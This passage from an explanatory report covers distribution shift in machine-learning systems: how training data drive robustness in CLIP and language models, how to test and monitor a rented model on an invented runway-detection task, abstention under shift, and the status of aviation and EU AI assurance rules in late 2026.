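The runway team in the invented example can compare its data with the ODD because it collected the data itself. A company that rents a large pretrained model usually can't make this comparison, because the vendor trained the model on huge amounts of text or images, mostly from the web, and often keeps the data secret. Even with access, nobody could look through hundreds of millions of images. The company therefore has no direct way to measure how much of its operating domain the training data cover, or how far a new input is from the nearest training record.

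Such models also accept almost any input. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that what users type next depends on their choices, the model's replies and the design of the interface, so past conversations don't determine it. A model's average benchmark score therefore can't be assumed to hold for a particular use unless someone can justify why the benchmark resembles that use.

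A test that looks new may have been in the training data. Older tests used kinds of images that were missing from a small, known training set. *OODBench* (2026) notes that this approach fails for models trained on very large collections, because the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined. Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own models on data they control.

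### Why CLIP coped with new kinds of images

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their captions. Most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet, but CLIP lost only about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's smaller drop.

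They measured each model against the straight-line trend, described earlier, between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β gives the accuracy on new data that is typical of ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score.

To test whether captions made the difference, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on these images with the text and others with ordinary class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same trend, so the captions added no robustness. They then trained a model on 15 million Flickr images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training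 on the same collection.

The number of images, the wording of the prompts and the loss function didn't explain the robustness either, which left the training distribution as the explanation. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the diversity of that distribution, but they compared whole collections, so they can't tell which property matters.

### Copies of the test and images in the same style

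CLIP might have done well simply because its training data contained the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this with LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches. A CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies in the training data, and 35% of those with no similar training image. Even if the model had classified only 35% of the copied sketches correctly, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

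They then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, which took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches seemed to explain little of CLIP's advantage.

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and others showed that the removal had been too narrow. It took out a sketch of a dog if the test had a similar one, but left many other drawings. Even after the researchers had pruned the collection for six tests at once, at least 6.4% of what remained was drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used them to build a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images:

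| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't reduce it.

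A vendor's assurance that it removed copies of a test from the training data therefore addresses only a small part of the problem. A customer who needs a model to recognise drawings can still rely on a good score on drawings, but that score is not evidence that the model will cope with a style that is rare on the web.

### Training data and language models

Language models show a similar dependence on data. For *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured how a model's loss on general text, Lₓ, relates to its loss on a test task, L_y, and found that the relation usually follows

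L_y ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y.

Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses a model can reach with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer had little effect, and changing the model's size had almost none.

They also compared two very different architectures, Mamba and Llama, at about 420 million parameters. The table gives the average loss on five test tasks, where lower is better:

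| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The choice of text changed the average by up to 0.87, while the choice of architecture changed it by at most 0.16. More than half of FineWeb-Edu's advantage came from one task, a set of exam questions called MMLU. The models trained on C4 did slightly better on two tests of common sense. The best data therefore depend on the use, and a customer can't infer from a vendor's average how a model will perform on the customer's own task.

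These models are small by current standards, and the study covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Vendors now add long stages of further training, which could change the relation.

Experiments extend the finding to models that handle both images and text. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that better selection of pretraining data produced large gains that carried over to unfamiliar data, with the architecture, training recipe and computing budget held constant. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), the broadest mixture of data gave the best results on questions about images, but it may have slightly worsened the prediction of unfamiliar text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a small model trained to look up objects in a list. Adding images to its training raised its average accuracy on text problems outside the training distribution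 to 69.5%, well above that of the same kind of model trained on text alone.

Broad data can still lack a necessary combination. Many vision-language models join an image model to a language model through a small adapter, which developers train on images paired with text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tests what happens when those pairs leave out a concept that both original models already know, such as zebras. None of the combined models could detect the missing concepts. A customer would have no reason to suspect this gap, because the image model can recognise a zebra and the language model can describe one.

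### Can these models reason beyond their data?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these steps mostly reproduce patterns from the training data and become unreliable when a problem differs from that data.

To control the data completely, researchers trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row. The models solved 100% of new problems that used combinations from training. When they had trained on three of the four combinations, they solved 0.01% of problems with the fourth. When one of the operations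 was new, they solved none.

One of these failures was on a task that looks especially simple. Moving each letter 13 places twice gives back the original string. Models trained on the other three combinations wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but almost never gave the original string as the answer. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

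The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Two public models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the letter problems. New data making up about 15 of every 100,000 records was enough for a model to start solving an unfamiliar combination.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the difference between the training and test distributions, but it can't show that models must fail on new problems, because the actual error may be lower. When the two distributions don't overlap at all, the bound is more than twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't constrain the error.

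The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. It also cites Levent Alpöge's formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Both were famous open problems. No training document contained the proofs, so the models can't have copied them.

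These results refute the broad claim that AI reasoning fails on problems beyond the training examples, but they don't show how often it succeeds. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Such a search can succeed even if thousands of attempts fail, as long as one works and a proof checker can confirm it. A hospital that asks a model to summarise a patient's record has no comparable checker for the summary.

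The method's originality is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "beyond the data". A new proof may combine familiar techniques in an untried order, just as a new photograph can lie well inside the support of the training distribution. Zhao and colleagues know exactly which combinations their models trained on, but those models learned little besides letter puzzles. The mathematical systems learned from far more material, and outsiders can't check which techniques it included. If people call every success "in distribution" after the fact, no result could count against the 2025 argument. Someone choosing a model would learn more from how often it gets a particular kind of task right.

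### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed questions to avoid contamination, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four close variants built from one seed question. Only about 20% of the questions are public.

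The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants in each family of questions, their average fell to 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

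Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the relevant one for a workflow that fails after a single wrong answer. Neither score estimates the error rate in ordinary use, because every family of questions was built from one that had already caused an error.

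### Testing a closed model before relying on it

Customers can partly make up for missing evidence about training data by testing the model on their own task. The first step is to limit the task. Mukundan and colleagues argue that assumptions about future inputs may be justified for a bounded workflow when they wouldn't be for an open-ended chatbot. They recommend stating which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions the evidence covers.

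Suppose the invented runway team wants to use a rented vision-language model to tag archived images by light, weather and runway surface for its coverage count. The team uses a named version of the model only on images from its own cameras, with one fixed English prompt and a closed list of tags, and a person tags everything else.

Next, the team chooses 400 flights at random from the past year, takes one image from each, and has people tag the images without seeing the model's answers. The model is right on 388 images, or 97%, with a 95% interval of 94.8% to 98.3%. The team has never published these images, so they can't have been in the training data unless the vendor obtained them from the team. The team's contract should prevent the vendor from training on images the team submits.

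General benchmarks can miss errors that matter in a particular workflow. For example, a summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" could still score highly for fluency. In an evaluation described by Mukundan and colleagues, 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits contained invented content and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

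The test should include the people who will use the output, too. Mukundan and colleagues also describe a study of 1,298 people in which participants who used a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some participants gave the model incomplete information or didn't follow its advice.

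The team then submits each of the 400 images in four forms: the original, a slightly cropped copy, a mirror image, and the original with the list of tags in a different order. None of these changes should affect the answer. Suppose the model's answers differ for 40 images, including nine of the 12 it originally got wrong. If a person checks those 40 and corrects the errors, only three wrong tags remain. The model gives the same wrong answer to all four forms of these three images, so comparing the forms can't reveal the errors.

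A model that tagged every image "clear" would also pass this consistency test, so the team needs pairs of images in which one detail changes the correct answer. *CompoSET* (2026) applies this idea to descriptions of images. Models that process images and text separately, as CLIP does, scored no better than chance, including some that had done well on earlier benchmarks. Larger models and more data improved the scores only modestly.

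For each test, the team records the model version, date, settings, prompt and any connected tools. It should ask the vendor for a version that won't change, because an update can involve new training data and change performance even if the product's name stays the same. If any recorded item changes, the team repeats the test and compares the results image by image.

Suppose a new version makes 10 errors on the 400 images, down from 12, but 7 of them are on the 40 night images, up from 2. Overall accuracy has risen from 97% to 97.5%, while accuracy at night has fallen from 95% to 82.5%. The fall could be due to chance because there are only 40 night images, so the team should label more night images before it switches. If it adjusts the prompt to fix these errors, it will also need a fresh sample.

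## Monitoring for shift and responding to it

A new model version at least comes with a version number. Cameras age, airlines change routes and airports repaint runways without any such notice, so a model that passed every test before deployment still needs checks in use. The checks below run from quickest to slowest, with the invented runway model as the example:

| Check | What it examines | Runway example | What it can miss |
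|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the input | One image | The frame is complete, recent and not a repeat of the last one | A sharp image of an unfamiliar scene |
| Membership of the ODD | One image and its flight data | The distance is between 1 and 3 nautical miles | Conditions that nobody listed, such as snow |
| Distance from the training data | One image | The nearest training image is within the cut-off | Differences that the chosen features don't capture |
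| Input mix | Hundreds of flights | The share of dusk approaches matches the test data | A new correct answer for the same image |
| Accuracy | A labelled sample of flights | The predicted corners match the surveyed ones | Failures in rare conditions |

The order matters because an invalid input can pass the later checks. If the camera fails and sends a black frame, the aircraft's position is still inside the ODD, and the frame may be close to dark images in the training data.

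The first three checks finish before the aircraft uses the prediction, so they can stop a bad one. They also reject some good inputs, as the earlier distance cut-off did. The last two checks come too late to help the flights they examine, but they can reveal a gradual change in the images even when each image looks normal.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a single quantity such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses

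Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of images with a brightness of z or less. With K quantities, engineers can test each one and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

Images contain too many pixels for this to work well directly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers first. They added noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, rotated them or removed examples of one class, then counted how often each test detected the change. The best method overall used the classifier's own outputs, which are its probabilities for the ten classes:

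| New images | Detected from raw pixels | Detected from model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% |

With 100 images, the test on the model's outputs detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images.

Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognise 100 objects from one side and then received images from the other side. The tests detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

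Larger samples make alarms about harmless shifts more likely. Suppose the share of dusk approaches in the invented example rises from 10% to 12%, which lowers expected accuracy from 98.1% to 97.9%. With 10,000 independent approaches before the change and 10,000 after, the difference in dusk share is about 4.5 standard errors, so an alarm is almost certain.

Leest and colleagues note that the drift measures engineers monitor correlate only weakly with loss of performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead tracks disagreement between models, which is more closely related to errors. The method's guarantee of detecting a harmful shift depends on assumptions about how the data change.

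Accuracy can also fall without input tests detecting any change. Suppose an airport turns a runway into a taxiway but leaves the old markings in place. The images and the model's outputs look the same as before, but the model is now wrong to classify the strip as a runway, because aircraft must not land there. This is conditional shift, and no test on inputs or outputs alone can detect it.

When a monitor detects a change in the inputs, labeling a few of them can help show whether the change matters. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original model on the images that looked most distinctively new. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. Low accuracy on these images is a warning sign, but it doesn't estimate average accuracy because they are the most unusual ones.

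### Testing after every case

An engineer who runs an ordinary test for shift every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent and nothing changes. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the engineer looks at the results.

One kind works like a series of bets. In the method of Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, each new case gets a p-value, the share of cases that are at least as strange as it is. Without a shift, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on the next p-value. One possible bet multiplies the money by

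1 − (p − 0.5),

which is 1.4 when p = 0.1 and 0.6 when p = 0.9. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The probability that the money ever reaches £c is then at most 1/c, and an alarm at £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. If every new case had a p-value of 0.1, the gambler would pass £100 after 14 cases.

Prinster and colleagues run two series of bets side by side. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses the model's prediction errors, with earlier cases reweighted to match the new input mix. They illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

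- Only the input bets raise an alarm: the mix has changed harmlessly, for example towards younger patients whose risk is easy to predict.
- Both raise an alarm: the inputs have moved too far for reweighting, for example to patients much older than those in the training data.
- Only the error bets raise an alarm: this suggests conditional shift, for example a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

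The third diagnosis is the least certain, because the input bets can miss a small change in the inputs.

In a test on medical spending data, a harmless change in the input mix triggered an alarm from the betting test without reweighting, but not from the reweighted version. After a harmful conditional shift, the reweighted test raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an earlier sequential test with the same 1% false-alarm limit. Both the reweighted test and the earlier one need the correct answer for each case. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, so an alarm that takes 116 cases can still come late.

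### Auditing accuracy with labelled cases

The most direct check is to label a random sample from current use and count the errors. Suppose the runway team wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 98% to 95%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With error rates p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.05, the usual approximation for the sample size is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² = [(0.230 + 0.183) / 0.03]² ≈ 190.

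The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because errors come in whole numbers. With 190 cases and an alarm at eight errors, the false-alarm rate is about 4%, but the chance of detecting the fall is only 74%. An exact calculation gives about 230 cases, with an alarm at nine errors.

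The cases must be independent, so the team should take one image from each of 190 flights. After each landing, it can work out the correct positions of the runway corners from the surveyed runway coordinates and the aircraft's recorded position. If it audits every week, it again needs a sequential test or a stricter limit for each audit.

A random audit is a poor way to find failures in rare conditions. Suppose overall accuracy is 98%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 50% in a condition that makes up 2% of approaches. Overall accuracy then drops only to 97.2%, and a random audit needs about 2,100 cases to detect the change. If the team samples that condition separately, eight cases are enough, with an alarm at three errors. The team should therefore audit the most dangerous conditions separately.

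Automatic labels can reduce the number of human labels needed for monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label many cases and a few human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model has a 4% error rate on 10,000 images. On 200 other images, the second model's labels imply a 3% error rate, but human labels show 5%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (5% − 3%) = 6%.

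In the image experiment, one human-labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones arrived at each step while noise gradually increased. The average error rate since the start passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, modestly earlier than human labels alone, which took until about step 800. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the test. The total false-alarm allowance was 25%, which would be high for a safety system.

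An average since the start also reacts slowly when a model gets worse after a long good period. If the runway model has a 2% error rate on its first 1,000 flights and 5% afterwards, the average reaches 3% only after another 500 flights. An average over recent flights would react sooner but be less precise.

With no current labels at all, engineers can only estimate accuracy by assuming what kind of change occurred. Leest and colleagues tested this on their model of cancellations at a music service. They estimated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cancellations and false alarms. The table gives the average error in the estimate:

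| Assumption | Customers became less active | Software failed to match activity records |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is unchanged | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The mix of customers changed (importance weighting) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Only the recorded values changed (optimal transport) | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

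### Abstaining when confidence is low

Many systems accept a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. This works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, but a shift can weaken that relation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. As the damage increased, the accuracy gained by refusing the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning they classified the refused images correctly more often than the accepted ones. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet nearly every image still passed the confidence threshold.

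Recalibrating the models on clear images with temperature scaling did not help. This method divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on data with known answers. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A different output layer roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The clouds were simulated. The encoders also stayed fixed, so fully retrained models might behave differently.

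*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model's abstentions with those of an ideal rule, which refuses the inputs the model gets wrong before any it gets right. If the model is right on a fraction *a* of inputs and answers a fraction *c*, the ideal rule's accuracy on the inputs it answers is 100% when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* otherwise. If the runway model is right on 60% of images in night fog, refusing a fifth of them can raise its accuracy on the rest to at most 0.6/0.8 = 75%.

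Real classifiers fell further below this ideal as the corruption of CIFAR-10 images increased. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't close the gap, because the system would still refuse the same cases at any given refusal rate. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are several classes, but it made little difference in the tests.

A model's confidence may also not drop when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini answered questions about videos. Removing two-thirds of the frames changed its confidence only modestly.

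*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what it takes to repair an abstention rule after a shift. Its models identify what a user's request is about, and the system answers only when a trust score is high enough. The target was for at least 90% of answers to be correct. When 30% of requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the known categories, only 75.3% of answers were correct with the old threshold.

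Reweighting the calibration data to the exact new proportions restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the target. A team that must estimate the proportions therefore can't assume that reweighting has restored the required accuracy.

Conditional shift was harder to repair. In the simulation, some confident correct answers became errors while the inputs stayed the same, so there was no change in the inputs for reweighting to correct. At 5% severity, with a new threshold set using fresh labels, the system answered 51.7% of requests, and 91.3% of those answers were correct. At 10%, no threshold passed the statistical test, so the system answered no requests.

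The monitor also detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. It labelled 5% of traffic, so it had about 100 labels if each probe is one request. A shift of that size would change at most two or three of them.

### Choosing a response

Before changing the model, engineers should check whether the equipment or software that supplies its inputs has failed. If it has, they should repair it. Retraining on faulty records could fit the model to the fault, and the repair would then shift the inputs again.

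Rejecting individual inputs is suitable when few of them fail the checks and the system can work without those answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that rejecting some inputs makes guarantees possible even under arbitrary shift. It also describes methods that reject the whole new distribution. The runway team would do this by switching off the aid if an audit showed poor accuracy in every condition.

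If the task must continue, the system can hand over to a person or a simpler system. The person needs enough warning to act, and the simpler system must not be affected by the same fault. For example, a conventional runway detector that uses the same camera would not help when the lens is dirty. An aid that hands over frequently may also not be worth using.

Narrowing the ODD is appropriate when the failures share a condition that the system can recognise in flight, such as one airport or a range of distances. It does not require retraining.

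Recalibration suits label shift. The correction is

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds),

where the prior odds are the odds of an answer before anyone sees the input. In the earlier example of the pale strip, the prior odds of a runway rose from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six, which turns a probability of 31% into 73%. This correction would not fix a model that has never seen snow.

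Collecting more data is a suitable response when the model performs poorly in a condition with few training records and a model trained on more records from that condition performs better. The team can start collecting as soon as it finds the gap, while a narrower operational design domain (ODD) or a handover limits the harm.

Retraining is the slowest response, and the team should write down in advance what will trigger it. A reasonable trigger is a failed audit confirmed by a second sample, provided the team has ruled out a fault and has enough new data to train on. If there is only an input alarm, the team should move the next audit forward instead of retraining. The retrained model must pass the tests for both old and new conditions, and some products need approval for the change.

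The retest can require many new labels, especially if the model only just meets its target. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases it takes to have an 80% chance of showing that at least 90% of answers are correct. If the true error rate is 5%, testing one group takes 179 cases, and testing 50 groups together takes 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, testing the 50 groups takes 13,407 cases per group.

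Suppose the runway team's next audit finds 11 errors in 190 flights, nine of them among the 20 flights to an airport that has just replaced its runway lights. Accuracy elsewhere is 168/170, or 98.8%. The team removes that airport from the ODD at once, which excludes about a tenth of approaches, and labels a fresh sample from it to check whether the cluster was due to chance. If the errors recur, the team collects images of the new lights, including some from other airports that have installed them, and keeps one of those airports out of training for the retest.

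## What assurance programmes require and how to plan for shift

After the hypothetical runway team retrains its model for the new lights, it must convince the aviation regulator that the model is fit to return to service. In other industries, the reviewer may be an independent assessor or the manufacturer's own safety department. Reviewers rarely have time to repeat the team's work, so they judge it against standards, laws and guidance that list the evidence a developer must supply.

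### Arguments built from evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it is about safety. The top claim for the runway aid might be that it finds the runway on at least 95% of approaches in each condition in its ODD. Narrower claims support it, for example that the ODD lists the right conditions, that the test images came from those conditions and that their labels are correct. Each claim rests on evidence such as a test result or an airport survey. If all the test images came from summer, a reviewer can see that the claim about where the images came from fails.

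AMLAS, a free method that the University of York published in 2021, sets out how to build such a case for a machine learning component. Its data stage asks developers to write requirements for four properties:

- Relevance is how well the data match the intended use. The runway team might exclude drone photographs taken through a wide-angle lens.
- Completeness is how fully the data cover the operating conditions, which the earlier sections call coverage.
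- Accuracy is how correct the records and labels are. The team might limit how far a marked corner can lie from the surveyed one.
- Balance is how the records are distributed among the conditions.

None of the four directly measures information content. A dataset with a thousand near-identical frames for every combination of conditions could satisfy all of them, unless the team counts required data in flights instead of images.

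*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning systems, describes SMIRK, an automotive system that combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The safety case covers only inputs like those in the operational design domain (ODD), so it relies on the monitor to support the assumption that the model receives no others.

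The evidence in a case also varies in strength. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes mathematical proof, measured results, decisions by someone with the authority to make them, and engineering assumptions backed by reviews or tests. Only a proof settles its claim completely. For the runway model, accuracy at dusk is a measured result with a margin of error. The claim that the ODD omits nothing important is an engineering assumption. A manager's signature on the ODD is a decision, and it doesn't make that assumption any more likely to be true.

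### Aviation's W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers picture conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, build the product at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing each level against the matching requirements. EASA's process for machine learning joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers specify the model, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion can change the model's outputs, for example by rounding its parameters to fit a smaller chip. EASA expects developers to use the test data set in both verifications.

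Before collecting data, the applicant (the company seeking approval) writes data quality requirements. These cover accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin, protection against corruption, and whether the data will still apply during the period of use. They also state how complete and representative the data must be and how independent the test set must be. Specialists review the ODD parameters, their ranges and the links between them. The team then checks the data at every step and keeps enough records to reproduce each operation, from the source files to the finished data set. With these records, the runway team could trace the distances given in kilometres to the supplier that sent them.

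EASA also asks for a numerical limit on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One formula it offers is

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training records, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With 10,000 independent records, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 55 percentage points. With a million records it is still almost 9 points, and large neural networks are far more flexible than this. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to use, and accepts that a team can instead derive one from test results. For 2,000 independent test approaches, a standard formula, √[ln(1/δ)/2n], gives 2.7 points.

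Both calculations assume that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the data. A team could therefore fully meet this objective without knowing how its model performs in snow. EASA deals with shift separately by requiring applicants to specify how the system will monitor its ODD and performance, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data in service.

### What applies in December 2026

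Many of these documents are still drafts, and some finished ones are voluntary:

| Document | Field | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Aviation | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
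| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Voluntary specification since December 2024 |
| DoDM 5000.101 | US defence | Department manual since December 2024 |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Medical devices | Final guidance since December 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI in the EU | Law, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Any field | Voluntary standards, first published in 2024 |
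| AMLAS | Any field | Voluntary method since 2021 |

The most detailed aviation standard is still in draft. Since 2019, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been working on a joint document, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, on how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December. The volumes of supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so early users will have the requirements before the worked examples.

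EASA is separately developing its own rules. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from 10 November 2025, sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will connect them to the regulations for each kind of aviation activity. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions of use. They would also have to trace the data to their source and keep the data sets independent of one another. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

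A company that wants approval today therefore works mainly from Issue 02, which EASA describes as a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. Werner and colleagues point out that no regulatory guidance yet specifies which tools and methods will satisfy those objectives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes similar uncertainty among American developers about how to certify such systems with confidence.

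The EU's AI Act has also changed. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed Article 10's data requirements for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the law into working procedures.

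The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Authorities that write certain aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when those rules concern AI safety components. Article 10 will therefore affect the runway team mainly through whatever EASA includes in its final rules.

Documents outside aviation apply similar ideas. ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing car-safety standards to AI and treats a data set like any other component that engineers specify, build, verify and maintain. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* describes IEC PAS 63621, a 2026 medical-device specification that covers data from planning to decommissioning.

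ISO/IEC 5259 defines data quality and provides measures of it for any field. Its characteristics resemble the 24 listed in the *Data quality management guidebook* (2025) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Only a few of those 24, such as representativeness, diversity, balance and relevance, bear directly on shift. Others, such as portability and confidentiality, matter for managing data but don't affect how well a model performs under shift.

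### Who holds the test data

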